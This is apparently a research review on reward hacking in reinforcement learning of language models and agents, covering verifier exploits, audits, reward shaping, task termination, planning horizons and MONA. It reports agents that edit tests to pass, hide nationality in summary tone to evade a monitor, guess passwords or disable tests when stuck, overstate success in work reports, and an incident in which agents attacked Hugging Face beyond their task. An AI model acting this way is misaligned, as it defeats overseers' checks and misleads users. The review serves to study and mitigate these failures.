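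Even when some passing outputs are known to be exploits, the pass/fail record doesn't show which ones. Swapping the labels "correct" and "exploit" on every passing output would leave the record unchanged, but an update that made exploits rarer under the original labels would make correct outputs rarer under the swapped ones. So no method that relies on the record alone can guarantee fewer exploits without losing correct outputs.

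The theorem only rules out a guarantee that covers every possible labelling, so success on a particular task is still possible. Someone who reads the programs and knows what they should do has information that the proof excludes, and may spot an exploit immediately.

Regularization has the same limit, because a KL penalty depends only on the policy and the reference. For noise-free training that starts at the reference policy with a pass rate of $p_0$, Moya and colleagues show that the KL divergence can't exceed $(1-p_0)/\beta$. Pinsker's inequality then limits the change in the probability of exploits to the square root of half the divergence. In the coding task at a β of 1, this bound is 63 percentage points, whereas the exact optimum changes the probability by only 0.1 points. Below a β of about 0.4, the bound exceeds 100 points and is uninformative.

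The penalty can keep exploits near their original frequency, which helps if they were rare, but it doesn't reliably remove them. The gradient regularization that Ackermann and colleagues tested has the same limit because it uses only the reward and its derivatives. Their good results on particular tasks are consistent with the theorem.

### Checking some of the passes

To get around this limit, Moya and colleagues add audits, which reveal whether a passing output is correct. They use the audited exploits to estimate the direction in parameter space that makes exploits more likely. They then push the policy the opposite way, after removing the part of this correction that would change the pass rate. Because the correction doesn't affect the growth in the pass rate at that moment, any reduction in exploits it causes must be matched by an equal increase in correct outputs.

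Their experiment used a language model with half a billion parameters. It had to replace each of six digits with a pair of digits according to a rule, but the verifier checked only the last pair of the answer. Every prompt included a hint with a wrong beginning and the right ending, so copying the hint was an exploit. The researchers first trained the model on examples of correct answers, copied hints and failures, and then ran 20 rounds of GRPO without a KL penalty. Averaged over five runs, the results on new prompts were:

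| Training | Outputs that pass | Correct | Exploits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before GRPO | 69.5% | 30.5% | 39.1% |
| GRPO | 99.4% | 2.2% | 97.2% |
| GRPO, all passes audited | 98.9% | 97.2% | 1.7% |
| GRPO, a quarter of passes audited | 99.5% | 95.2% | 4.4% |

Plain GRPO reduced correct answers by more than 90% even though the pass rate was high, whereas conditioning the starting model on passing would have increased them. Auditing a quarter of the passes worked almost as well as auditing all of them, and took 72 checks per run instead of 293. Preserving the pass rate sped up learning but didn't improve the final result, because training against audited exploits alone reached 98.4% correct with full auditing.

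The task was favourable to audits because there was essentially one exploit, the labels were perfect, and any passing answer could be selected for an audit. The formal guarantee assumes that audits cover every exploit the policy might produce, but partial coverage was enough here.

### Exploits that spread from a few examples

*Countdown-Code* (Khalifa, Khan and colleagues, 2026) tested a pass/fail check that a model could tamper with. The model must combine given numbers with ordinary arithmetic to reach a target. It can rewrite both the file containing the problem and the file containing the test, so it can pass by solving the problem, changing the target to something easier, or making the test always succeed. The researchers measured the true reward, which training never used, by checking each expression against the original problem.

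Only two of eight models trained directly with GRPO learned to cheat. The other six got better at the arithmetic, which suggests that an imperfect check can still be useful if the model rarely tries to exploit it.

The researchers then fine-tuned models on about 15,600 passing solutions from o4-mini, an OpenAI reasoning model. About 1.2% of these were exploits, because o4-mini sometimes cheated when it couldn't find an answer. After this fine-tuning the models still almost never cheated, but most began to within 100 steps of reinforcement learning. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct ended up cheating on 96% of problems, nearly always by overriding the test. Llama3.1-8B never adopted the exploit, so a small share of bad examples doesn't always have this effect.

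Some models switched from correct solutions to exploits, a change that conditioning on passing could not produce. Cheating also carried over to a different set of programming problems. Among Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct's solutions that passed the visible tests there, the share another language model judged to be cheating rose from 3% to 38%.

In another experiment, the researchers varied the share of exploits among 2,000 examples from 5% to 20%. One model with 3 billion parameters ended up cheating about 80% of the time at every share, and fewer exploits only delayed this. In two other models of that size, fewer exploits also led to less cheating at the end.

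### Which remedies kept the true reward

Khalifa and colleagues tried several remedies on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. All of them kept cheating below 20%, but their effects on the true reward differed widely:

| Remedy | Effect on true reward |
|---|---|
| Strict instructions not to change the tests | Fell to zero |
| Milder instructions | Settled near 40% |
| Telling the model to cheat in training, then removing the instruction | Fell early, then partly recovered |
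| Reduced reward for passing by cheating | Recovered and kept improving |
| Removing exploits from the fine-tuning examples | Reached about 78%, the highest |

The two remedies that preserved performance both use information from outside the pass/fail check, which is consistent with the theorem by Moya and colleagues. Removing exploits from the examples requires checking each example for correctness once, while reducing the reward for cheating requires detecting it throughout training. Detection was easy here because every exploit involved changing a file, which a simple comparison reveals. Exploits that don't change files would be harder to penalize.

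Penalising exploits changes the direction of training because they no longer earn as much as correct outputs. If exploits earn 0.75 in the coding task and β is 0.1, the optimum contains one exploit for about every 2,400 correct programs instead of one for every 200. But exploits still earn more than failures, so training would still favour them on problems that the model can't solve.

### A check that covers only part of the task

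A model can exploit a check without tampering with it. Some automatic checks test whether a reply obeys a formal constraint, such as containing exactly five numbers, but not whether it answers the question. In *Diagnosing and Correcting Reward Hacking in Verifiable Instruction Following*, Yoon, Seo and colleagues (2026) trained small models in five configurations on such checks, with a KL penalty at a β of 0.001. On average, the models' success rate on constraints rose from 27.0% to 44.9%, but the quality of their answers, rated from 1 to 10 by a stronger model, fell from 4.5 to 3.0.

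Yoon and colleagues fixed this with a reward that has a floor and a ceiling. They measure the likelihood that the reference policy assigns to a reply when given the question without the constraint. Rewarding this likelihood without limit led to repetitive text, which is easy to predict but useless. They therefore set an acceptable range for each prompt, using two replies that the reference policy wrote before training. The lower end is the likelihood of its reply to the question with the constraint, and the upper end is the likelihood of its reply to the question alone.

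A reply within the range gets a fixed bonus if it satisfies at least one constraint. A reply below the range gets only the reward for its constraints, and a reply above it gets nothing. Quality stayed at 4.6, but the success rate on constraints rose only to 34.6%, so the ceiling reduced the gain in that rate by more than half. The method also relies on the reference policy answering the plain question well, because that answer sets the standard.

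### Caps and curves for graded scores

Many qualities have no natural pass mark, so developers who use a reward model must choose where its score should level off. The coding task shows how much this choice matters. The sigmoid in the table is $\sigma(x)=1/(1+e^{-x})$, which rises from 0 to 1 and is steepest at $x=0$.

| Scoring | Correct program | Exploit | Highest true reward at any β | Exploits as β approaches 0 |
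|---|---|---|---|---|
| Graded | 1 | 2 | 78% | 100% |
| Sigmoid of the graded score | 0.73 | 0.88 | 88% | 100% |
| Graded, capped at 1.5 | 1 | 1.5 | 92% | 100% |
| Graded, capped at 1 | 1 | 1 | 99.5% | 0.5% |

Any score that favors exploits even slightly leads to the same bad end point as β approaches zero. The sigmoid and the higher cap only make it easier to stop at a good policy along the way. Capping the score at 1 removes the advantage, but to set that cap, a developer has to know what a correct program scores. If programs varied in quality, a low cap would also remove the incentive to write a better one.

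Fu, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Reward Shaping to Mitigate Reward Hacking in RLHF*, compared reward caps and curves on a model with 2 billion parameters. They trained the model with PPO against a reward model, then had another language model compare its answers with its answers from before reinforcement learning. Lower reward caps reduced the proxy reward and raised the win rate. Raising the KL coefficient from 0.01 to 0.1 had the same effect. This is compatible with Gao and colleagues' finding that a KL penalty acts like early stopping, since both hold back a run that would otherwise go past its peak performance.

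The curve $\sigma(r-r_{\mathrm{ref}})$ worked best, where $r$ is the new answer's score and $r_{\mathrm{ref}}$ is a reference answer's score. Training starts near the steepest part of this curve, so the model learns quickly at first and gains less as its score rises. Curves that did not use the reference score gave lower win rates. A curve shifted to the right also failed because it rose too slowly at first and then levelled off abruptly, and reward hacking followed late in training.

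The win rates below, adjusted for answer length, are for a standard set of instructions after one pass through the training data. A rate of 50% means no improvement over the model before reinforcement learning.

| Treatment of the reward | Win rate |
|---|---|
| None | 0.1% |
| Standardized by mean and standard deviation | 0.03% |
| Clipped to one standard deviation around the mean | 0.0% |
| Logarithm of a sigmoid | 47.6% |
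| Rescaled between the lowest and highest reward so far | 67.0% |
| Sigmoid relative to a reference answer | 70.8% |

Clipping around the mean may have failed partly because the mean rises as the policy improves, which raises the cap too. A moving cap can't be the whole explanation, because the limits used for rescaling also move during training, and rescaling worked well.

Part of the sigmoid's benefit is probably unrelated to exploits. PPO trains a second network, the critic, to predict future reward, and very large rewards make this prediction unstable. Fu and colleagues found a smaller benefit with GRPO, which has no critic, and take this as support for the explanation. The benefit may also be smaller because GRPO divides by the standard deviation of the rewards, which enlarges small differences. Two answers with rewards of 0.98 and 0.99 get advantages of −1 and 1, the same as two answers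 with rewards of 0 and 1. A curve that only flattens near the top can therefore lose much of its effect, but a hard cap or a pass/fail check still gives advantages of zero when all the answers reach the cap or pass.

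## Ending a task when its goal is met

A pass/fail reward gives all passing outputs the same score, but it doesn't make an agent stop once it has produced one. A developer can add a rule that ends the task at the first success, much as Simon's seller stops taking offers once the house is sold.

### A state with nothing left to earn

In goal-conditioned reinforcement learning, an agent acts step by step to reach a given goal, such as driving a robot to a charging station. A goal test checks after each step whether the agent has reached the goal. If so, the agent gets a reward of 1 and enters an absorbing state, which it can never leave and where all further rewards are zero.

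The absorbing state removes any incentive to keep working after success. If the robot instead earned a reward of 1 for every step it spent at the station, it would gain by staying there as long as possible and by stopping anyone from moving it.

Until it succeeds, the agent still maximizes its chance of reaching the goal, however much extra work that takes, and it gets the same reward for arriving after 5,000 steps as after five. Developers who want speed can discount the reward, so that success at step $T$ is worth $\gamma^T$ for some $\gamma$ below 1, or subtract a penalty $c$ for each step, so that it is worth $1-cT$.

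| Steps to the goal | Discounting, γ = 0.99 | Step cost, c = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| 50 | 0.61 | 0.50 |
| 200 | 0.13 | −1.00 |

Both methods also give a higher return to an exploit that passes the goal test after five steps than to a legitimate solution that takes 50.

Unlike discounting, a per-step penalty can make giving up worthwhile. Suppose the agent can quit for a reward of zero, and each further step succeeds with probability $p$, giving a reward of 1. Under discounting, continuing is always worth more than zero, so the agent never quits. Success takes $1/p$ more steps on average, so with a penalty of $c$ per step, continuing is worth $1-c/p$, and the agent should quit if $p$ is below $c$.

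If the penalty is too high, the agent quits tasks it could have finished. In *RLVP*, Li and Shi (2026) trained agents with penalties but no reward for the outcome, and task success fell to zero in every run because doing nothing avoids all penalties. They recommend keeping the reward for success and penalizing specific harmful actions instead of a lack of progress. On a set of command-line tasks, this cut a 4-billion-parameter model's violations from 3.7 to 0.7 per task, though the model rarely solved the tasks with or without the penalty.

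A time limit ends the task after a fixed number of steps, whether or not the agent has succeeded. This limits effort directly but can make exploits more attractive near the deadline. With one step left, a shortcut that works half the time beats an intended solution that needs ten more steps. Learning algorithms also have to treat reaching the goal and running out of time differently, because no more reward is available after the goal is met, while a run stopped only to save training time could still have earned some.

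### How agent products decide that a task is done

A language model agent works in a loop. The model writes a reply that may call tools, for example to edit a file or run a command. The surrounding software carries out these calls, adds the results to the conversation and runs the model again. According to Anthropic's developer documentation, the loop ends when its model, Claude, replies without calling a tool. OpenAI's loop similarly ends when the model returns a final output, and raises an error if the model exceeds a set number of turns. Strands Agents, another toolkit, describes a reply with no further tool calls as "the normal successful termination". None of these basic loops tests whether the task succeeded, so completion depends on the model's judgement.

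Limits on turns and spending are optional in Anthropic's toolkit. Anthropic calls a budget a good default for agents in production, because an open-ended request such as "improve this codebase" can run for a long time.

OpenAI and Anthropic have both added a `/goal` command for longer tasks to their coding agents, Codex and Claude Code. Willison (2026), in *Codex CLI 0.128.0 adds /goal*, reported in April that Codex could now keep looping until it judged a goal complete or used up its token budget. The table draws on OpenAI's *Using Goals in Codex* and Anthropic's *Keep Claude working toward a goal*.

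| | Codex | Claude Code |
|---|---|---|
| Who judges completion | The model doing the work | A separate, smaller model |
| Evidence | Files, test results and other output, which the model can inspect | The conversation only |
| If the goal is out of reach | Stops at a blocker that needs the user | The judge can declare the goal impossible, which ends it |
| Limit on length | A budget, which does not count as completion when it runs out | A limit on turns or time that the user writes into the goal |

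Using a separate judge means the working model doesn't assess its own work, but the judge can check only what that model has put into the conversation. If the model has weakened a test, the conversation may show only a passing result. Anthropic therefore suggests including constraints in the goal, such as not modifying other test files. Users can also have a script check the result after every turn, which is closer to the goal test in reinforcement learning.

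The wording of the goal also matters in Codex, because the same text serves as the starting prompt and the standard for completion. OpenAI recommends stating what evidence would prove success and when the agent should stop and report that it is blocked.

### Retrying until the tests pass

Suppose an agent in the coding task samples programs from the base model until one passes the tests. Each attempt passes with probability 0.201, so the agent needs about five attempts on average, and 0.5% of the programs it returns are exploits. Pass/fail training approaches the same proportion as β goes to zero.

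If no correct program can pass, perhaps because one test expects a wrong value, then only an exploit can, and each attempt still has a 0.1% chance of being one. Without a cap, the loop runs until it produces an exploit, which takes 1,000 attempts on average. With a cap of $k$ attempts, the chance that it ends with an exploit is $1-0.999^k$.

| Cap on attempts | Solvable tasks left unfinished | Unsolvable tasks that end in an exploit |
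|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10.6% | 1.0% |
| 20 | 1.1% | 2.0% |
| 50 | 0.001% | 4.9% |
| 1,000 | about 0% | 63.2% |
| None | 0% | 100% |

A goal test limits effort only when the goal is reachable. A cap of 50 barely affects results on solvable tasks and prevents most exploits on unsolvable ones. If 100 out of 1,000 tasks are unsolvable, an uncapped loop produces about 104 exploits and a capped one about nine.

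The cap limits the risk of an exploit only if nobody restarts the loop. Twenty runs of 50 attempts together have the same 63.2% chance of an exploit as one run of 1,000. Claude Code, for instance, resets its turn count and timer when a user resumes a session with an active goal.

The calculation also assumes that failures don't change what the model tries next. Real agents read error messages and adapt, which helps on solvable tasks but may make exploits more likely on unsolvable ones. If the chance of an exploit started at 0.1% per attempt and doubled after every ten attempts, a cap of 50 attempts would still leave a 27% chance of at least one exploit.

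### When no option is good enough

Researchers have studied unreachable standards in the multi-armed bandit problem, the setting that Reverdy and colleagues used. Tamatsukuri and Takahashi (2018), in *Guaranteed satisficing and finite regret*, compare two satisficers. The simpler one chooses at random until some option's observed average exceeds the aspiration level $R$, and then exploits what it has found. The other, called risk-sensitive satisficing, always chooses the option with the highest value of

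$$n_i\,(E_i-R),$$

where $n_i$ is the number of times it has tried option $i$ and $E_i$ is the average payoff so far.

While every option falls short of the aspiration level, these values are all negative, and rarely tried options tend to have the values closest to zero. For example, at an aspiration level of 0.7, an option that has averaged 0.6 over seven tries has a value of −0.7, and one that has averaged 0.4 over two tries has a value of −0.6. The agent chooses the second, even though its average is lower. Tamatsukuri and Takahashi prove that this agent eventually settles on satisfactory options if at least one exists.

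Shinriki, Kono and Takahashi (2026), in *Satisficing as competitive Bayesian weighting*, simulated agents choosing among eight options with random success rates. The aspiration level was 100%, so no option met it. The risk-sensitive agent never settled on an option, and its total loss compared with always choosing the best one grew linearly.

This follows from the formula, because always choosing the option with the highest value keeps $n_i(R-E_i)$ roughly equal across options. The agent therefore tries each option in inverse proportion to its shortfall, $R-E_i$. If two options succeed 60% and 40% of the time and the aspiration level is 100%, the agent keeps giving the better option only 60% of its tries. It averages 0.08 fewer successes per try than it would by always choosing the better option, which is only slightly better than the 0.10 it would lose by choosing at random.

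One way out is to optimize while nothing meets the standard, which is what a competing method called SAT-UCB+ does. Shinriki and colleagues instead lower the aspiration level as evidence accumulates. If $g$ is the option with the best average so far, they calculate a level for every other option $j$,

$$S_j=E_g+\frac{\tau_j}{1-\tau_j}\,(E_g-E_j),\qquad \tau_j=e^{-n_jD_j},$$

where $D_j$ is the KL divergence between success-or-failure outcomes at the rates $E_j$ and $E_g$. The agent uses the highest of these levels, or the original level if that is lower. With averages of 0.6 and 0.4, ten tries of the worse option lower the aspiration level from 1 to 0.76, and 50 tries lower it to 0.604. The standard thus approaches the best observed average as the agent becomes more certain that the alternatives are worse.

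In the simulation, this adjustment led to smaller losses than a fixed aspiration level or SAT-UCB+ did. But the simulation counts only missed payoffs as losses, and none of its options is an exploit. A coding agent that responds to failure by turning to approaches it has rarely tried may end up editing the tests. It needs a lower standard that people would also accept, such as a clear report of why the task can't be done.

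### Agents on tasks they cannot finish

In some benchmarks, this kind of report is the right answer. In ImpossibleBench, which *EPISTEME* (2026) describes, an agent must write a function that matches a description and passes its tests, but the benchmark's designers have altered the tests to contradict the description. In 103 tasks, one test requires a wrong value, and in another 103, two tests require different values for the same input. An agent should report the faulty test. If it passes the tests anyway, it has either changed the test file or tailored its program to the faulty test, and an automatic check can detect both.

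*Knowing When to Stop* (Chen, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) measured what agents do when their computing environment makes a task impossible. The researchers added obstacles, such as read-only source files, to 102 solvable software repair tasks. Some obstacles disappeared after a retry and others only prevented testing, but six kinds required outside help. For these six, the researchers marked the step in each run at which the agent had seen enough to know it was stuck. Each run had a budget of 80 steps, and the agent could end it at any time by submitting its work as unverified.

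The eight models gathered enough evidence in 98.6% of these runs, after 7.5 steps on average, but seldom stopped soon afterwards. Some guessed passwords, tried to read protected credentials or disabled tests. Gemini 3.5 Flash made such unsafe requests in 18.0% of its runs, while no other model exceeded 4.2%. Every unsafe request the researchers detected came after the agent had enough evidence to stop, partly because most of a long run comes after that point.

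The researchers then added a tool for asking a person for help and told the agents when to use it:

| Behaviour when outside help was needed | Without the tool | With the tool |
|---|---|---|
| Used up the step budget | 34.0% | 6.7% |
| Average tool calls after sufficient evidence | 38.9 | 17.5 |
| Stopped within ten steps of sufficient evidence | 20.3% | 45.7% |
| Made an unsafe request after sufficient evidence | 3.9% | 0.7% |

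The experiment doesn't separate the effect of the tool from that of the instructions. It suggests that agents need more than permission to stop, since they could already submit unverified work. The effect varied by model. The share of runs that used up the budget fell by 73 percentage points for Kimi K2.5. The smaller of two Qwen models asked for help in only 19.7% of runs. Two GPT-5.6 models never used up the budget, even without the tool.

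Making it easier to stop also led some agents to give up too soon. In ten runs, an agent asked for help with an obstacle that would have disappeared after another try, and all ten repairs failed.

Chen and colleagues added a monitor to the Qwen model that rarely asked for help. The monitor recognizes patterns of errors and reminds the agent to review what it can still do. On new tasks, the agent asked for help in 42.5% of blocked runs, up from 16.3%. When the researchers removed the obstacle after each request, the share of successful repairs rose from 7.6% to 21.8%. On tasks without obstacles, the success rate barely changed.

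Chen and colleagues attribute this persistence to training that rewards finishing tasks, but they did not train any models to test this explanation. They see the same tendency in the Hugging Face incident of July 2026. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), OpenAI's agents coordinated an attack on Hugging Face over several days. The attack went far beyond the task OpenAI had assigned the agents.

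### Claims of success

An agent can also end a task by wrongly reporting that it has succeeded. In *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents*, Yang, He and colleagues (2026) checked 435 reports from real conversations between developers and coding agents against the records of the work. They found at least one unfaithful claim in 37.2% of the reports. They also counted wrong figures, faulty explanations and claims that went beyond the evidence, so this percentage is not the rate of false completion.

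In a separate set of 339 claims that agents admitted were wrong or unsupported after a user objected, 69.3% overstated success, though users may be more likely to notice this kind of error than others. In one case, an agent merged some changes, passed 225 tests and reported that it was done, but it had sent the work to the wrong place and the user's request was still unfinished. A goal test based only on those tests would have ended the task.

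Yang and colleagues also tested how well a model can find unfaithful claims in a report when given the record of the work. GPT-6 Astra found 60% of them when simply asked to look, and 87% when told to check each claim against the record using a list of common errors. The judge in Claude Code has the narrower task of deciding whether one condition holds, and the user can require proof such as the output of a test command. But it is a smaller model by default, and it can't open files to check for problems the output doesn't show.

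## Limited planning depth and short horizons

Ending a task when the agent succeeds removes the reward for further work, but the agent may still plan far ahead to succeed. Developers often also limit how far ahead it plans, mainly because long plans take a lot of compute and are hard to learn.

### Depth, discounting and episode length

Search depth is the number of steps a planner simulates before it acts. Suppose an action lowers the planner's reward by 1 now but prepares for a gain of 3 after twenty steps. If its search depth is less than twenty, the planner counts the loss but not the gain, so it skips the action however large the gain is.

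With a discount factor of $\gamma$, the preparatory step is worth taking only if $3\gamma^{20}>1$, so $\gamma$ must exceed $3^{-1/20}$, or about 0.947. The weights $1,\gamma,\gamma^2,\dots$ add up to $1/(1-\gamma)$, which researchers call the effective horizon. At the threshold, it is about 19 steps.

| γ | Effective horizon | Present value of 3 after 20 steps | Present value of 300 after 20 steps |
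|---|---|---|---|
| 0.75 | 4 steps | 0.01 | 0.95 |
| 0.90 | 10 steps | 0.36 | 36.5 |
| 0.95 | 20 steps | 1.08 | 107.5 |
| 0.99 | 100 steps | 2.45 | 245.4 |

A payoff beyond the effective horizon can still affect the agent's choices if it is large enough. With $\gamma = 0.9$, the agent skips the preparatory step for a payoff of 3 but takes it for a payoff of 300, although both arrive ten steps beyond the effective horizon.

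Episode length is the number of steps the agent takes in training before its environment resets. If episodes last ten steps and the reward for a preparatory step would come later than that, the agent never receives the reward during training, so training discourages the preparatory step at any $\gamma$. But a developer can train an agent in ten-step episodes and then let it run for thousands of steps in deployment.

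All these limits are measured in steps, and a step can be a token, a command or a day's work. An effective horizon of 100 steps could therefore cover a paragraph of text or more than three months of work.

### Why looking less far ahead can help

A plan that looks twenty steps ahead relies on twenty predictions. If each is right 95% of the time and the errors are independent, all twenty are right only 36% of the time. *The Dependence of Effective Planning Horizon on Model Accuracy* (Jiang, Kulesza et al., 2015) shows that an agent with an inaccurate model can do better by planning with a smaller discount factor $\gamma$ than the one used to evaluate it.

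Planning far ahead with little data can be seen as a case of overfitting. If the rewards are known but the effects of actions are not, the discount factor $\gamma$ determines how many policies could be optimal. When $\gamma$ is zero, only the policy that always takes the highest immediate reward is optimal. In a world with ten states and two actions, at least 256 of the 1,024 possible policies could be optimal when $\gamma$ is close to 1, and a planner with little data can easily pick the wrong one.

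Let $\gamma_{\mathrm{eval}}$ be the discount factor that measures success, $R_{\max}$ the largest possible reward, and $n$ the number of times the agent has sampled each action in each state. Jiang and colleagues prove that, with probability at least $1-\delta$, the loss from planning with $\gamma$ is at most

$$\frac{\gamma_{\mathrm{eval}}-\gamma}{(1-\gamma_{\mathrm{eval}})(1-\gamma)}R_{\max}+\frac{2R_{\max}}{(1-\gamma)^2}\sqrt{\frac{1}{2n}\ln\frac{2|S||A||\Pi_\gamma|}{\delta}},$$

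where $|S|$, $|A|$ and $|\Pi_\gamma|$ are the numbers of states, actions and possibly optimal policies. The first term is the cost of ignoring later rewards, and it shrinks as $\gamma$ rises. The second is the cost of errors in the model, and it grows with the square of the effective horizon. Doubling the horizon therefore takes at least sixteen times as much data to keep the second term constant. This is an upper bound, so the actual loss may be much smaller.

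Jiang and colleagues tested the prediction in random worlds with ten states and two actions, where $\gamma_{\mathrm{eval}}$ was 0.99. Their planners used models estimated from 2 to 20 samples of each action in each state. As $\gamma$ rose, plans kept improving when measured in the estimated model, but in the true world they improved and then got worse. The best $\gamma$ in the true world was higher when there was more data.

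This reason for a short horizon weakens as models improve. With an accurate model, shallow planning saves computation but can only match or worsen the result of deeper planning. Jiang, Singh and Tewari, in *On Structural Properties of MDPs that Bound Loss Due to Shallow Planning*, study which features of a problem keep that loss small.

A better world model also doesn't fix a faulty reward, and may help an agent exploit it. In an appendix, Karwowski and colleagues examined whether short-sighted agents suffer less from an imperfect proxy reward. They varied the discount factor $\gamma$ between 0 and 1 in random worlds with 8 to 64 states and measured how far the true reward fell from its peak as optimization pressure increased.

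Myopic agents lost less true reward, but the effect was tiny. On the fitted line, the average drop rises from 0.3% of the possible range of true reward at a $\gamma$ near 0 to 1.0% near 1. Differences in $\gamma$ explained about 0.5% of the variation between cases, while the angle between proxy and true reward explained about 8%. The researchers used the same $\gamma$ to discount the true reward, so they scored myopic agents mainly on short-term outcomes. The result does not show whether a myopic agent serves people's long-term interests better or worse.

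### Long-run value in a shallow search

A shallow search can still account for distant consequences if it uses an estimate of them. Many planners get this estimate from a value function, which predicts the total future reward from a given state. The planner simulates a few steps, then adds the predicted value of each state where the simulation stops, called a leaf, to the reward collected on the way there.

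In the twenty-step example, the value of the state after the preparatory step is $3\gamma^{19}$. A planner that looks one step ahead then calculates

$$-1+\gamma\cdot 3\gamma^{19}=3\gamma^{20}-1,$$

exactly as a planner that simulates all twenty steps would. With a perfect value function, one step of search is enough to choose the best long-term policy. With an imperfect one, the planner's foresight depends on how well the value function predicts distant rewards, which improves with training.

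AlphaZero, DeepMind's program for chess, shogi and Go, searches a small part of the possible continuations and uses a neural network to estimate the outcome from the positions where the search stops. The network learned from the results of complete games that the program played against itself, so its estimates can reflect how whole games turn out even when the search covers only a few moves.

A cap on search depth limits foresight only if the leaf values also cover a short horizon. A developer can set them to zero, or train the value function to predict rewards over only the next few steps. Lowering $\gamma$ also shortens the value function's effective horizon, though large distant payoffs can still outweigh the discount.

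### Short tasks joined into long ones

With memory, an agent's actions in one episode can affect later ones. Suppose an agent works on the same software project in ten-step episodes. It writes notes in the first episode, and they save it much more effort in the third than they took to write. If training scores each episode separately, writing the notes only lowers the agent's reward, but if it scores the episodes together, the effort saved later makes writing them worthwhile. Even with separate scoring, training teaches the agent to use any notes it finds, because they help it in the later episodes.

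Agents already accumulate experience in this way. *Multiscale Policy Optimization for Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) lists work on agents that use this experience to refine their tools, workflows and memory. A short context window (the amount of text a model can read at once) does not prevent long tasks either, because the surrounding software can pass on a summary.

A short context window doesn't limit training to short horizons either. *RTPO* (2026) describes how agents are commonly trained on multi-turn tasks. The model generates each reply from a shortened or summarized history, but training joins all the turns into one sequence. Often the whole sequence gets a single advantage based on the final result, so a preparatory command in the first turn gets the same credit for success as the command that finishes the task.

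Rewarding an agent only for the final result is imprecise, because useless turns in a successful run get credit too, so researchers often add rewards for individual turns. *Beyond Monolithic Architectures* (2026) trained a group of search agents with a reward for how much each turn improved the answer. Using only the final result instead lowered scores by 3.9% on questions that needed one search step and by 15.2% on questions that needed several.

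Such rewards make long tasks easier to learn, but they don't by themselves make an agent short-sighted. If training still counts the rewards from later turns, an early action that makes those rewards easier to earn remains worthwhile.

### Training one step at a time

An agent trained only on immediate reward has little reason to prepare for anything, and may be useless on long tasks. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, try to keep the useful preparation and avoid exploits that need several steps. MONA stands for "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval". In ordinary reinforcement learning, the agent picks an action that maximizes the immediate reward plus the expected rewards of all later steps. Under MONA, the action $a_i$ in state $s_i$ maximizes only

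$$r^I(s_i,a_i)+r^A(s_i,a_i),$$

where $r^I$ is the immediate reward and $r^A$ is an approval score. An overseer, which can be a person or a model, sets this score by predicting how useful the action will be later. The actual result of later steps never affects the reward for this one.

In the twenty-step example, an overseer who understands the preparatory step can give it enough approval to outweigh its penalty of 1, and training will then encourage it. If the overseer sees no point in the step, training discourages it even if it would have led to a larger reward later.

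Farquhar and colleagues compared MONA with ordinary reinforcement learning in three settings, using the same step-by-step rewards for both. In the first, the language model Gemini 1.5 Flash wrote ten tests for a programming problem and then wrote code to pass them. A fixed model checked whether the tests were correct, but not whether they covered the problem. After about 500 training steps, the ordinary agent typically wrote one trivial test ten times. For a sorting problem, it tested a list that was already sorted, and its program returned the list unchanged. The MONA agent earned less training reward, but its programs did better on separate, high-quality tests.

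In the second setting, the model summarized a loan application and then decided on the loan from its summary alone. Another model penalized any mention of the applicant's nationality. The researchers built the data so that nationality always predicted the rewarded decision and cash flow predicted it 70% of the time. The reward was 1 for matching that decision and −1 otherwise, so a model that didn't use nationality could average at most 0.4.

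The MONA agent scored about that much. The ordinary agent scored higher by hiding nationality in the tone of its summaries, for instance by describing the same finances more negatively for an English applicant than for a Welsh one. Its score dropped sharply when the researchers changed only the stated nationality. In one run they accidentally rewarded mentions of nationality instead of penalizing them, and the agent still hid the information, so the penalty did not cause the concealment.

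The third setting was a small grid in which an agent is supposed to push one box into a hole. A camera ends the episode when it detects a box going in, but the agent can block the camera with one box and then push both in for twice the reward. Agents that optimized over more steps were more likely to block the camera. When blocking it took more boxes, and therefore more steps, agents could safely optimize over a longer horizon.

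Besides keeping an agent from discovering the exploit, MONA removed it from an agent that already used it. But the approval scores came from an optimal policy for the intended task, which developers of real systems don't have. When approval was very noisy, the agent needed a longer horizon to perform well, though at some horizons it still performed well without the exploit.

### Where the approval comes from

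MONA's safety depends on how the overseer arrives at the approval score. If the score equals the expected future reward under the best policy, MONA finds the same optimum as ordinary reinforcement learning, including any exploits. Farquhar and colleagues prove this and present it as a sign that MONA can perform well, but the same result holds for a search with a perfect value function at its leaves. Although the agent optimizes over only one step, the score already accounts for the reward from later steps.

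They demonstrated the problem in the loan setting. They gave each summary to a frozen copy of the model, which made the loan decision, and based the summary's approval score on the result. The agent again learned to convey nationality through tone. A prediction market could cause the same problem, because traders might notice the hidden signal, expect a high reward and bid accordingly without saying why.

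In the safest version, the overseer approves an action only if it would help carry out the overseer's own plan. This rules out most strategies the overseer hasn't thought of. Farquhar and colleagues expect that developers will often do better with an overseer who judges how promising an action looks, since people can evaluate many plans they couldn't produce.

Even that version limits what a system can learn. In 2016 DeepMind's Go program AlphaGo played a move against Lee Sedol that experts first took for a blunder and later called brilliant. Farquhar and colleagues say that MONA would make such a move difficult or impossible to learn, because no human overseer would have approved it. They don't recommend the method for current systems, whose exploits developers can usually still detect and correct.

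In *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox*, Heath (2026) replaced the ideal approval in the grid with learned approval. Two simple classifiers predicted whether an action belonged to intended or exploitative behaviour, and the reward was the difference between their predictions. The first two rows below come from data that the original researchers released, and the third is Heath's best run with learned approval.

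| Training | Intended behaviour | Exploit |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reinforcement learning | 7.7% | 91.5% |
| MONA with ideal approval | 99.9% | 0% |
| MONA with learned approval | 11.9% | 0% |

The zero in the last row means little because, as Heath points out, an agent that fails at nearly everything has no opportunity to use an exploit. Heath's runs lasted at most 3,072 training steps, compared with about a million in the original work, and most configurations had only one run. More training might have improved the agent or brought the exploit back.

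### Exploits that fit in one step

MONA does not protect against exploits that need only a single action. In the coding task, the agent writes the exploit in one step, so a one-step horizon does not prevent it. The same exploit was possible in Farquhar and colleagues' programming setting.

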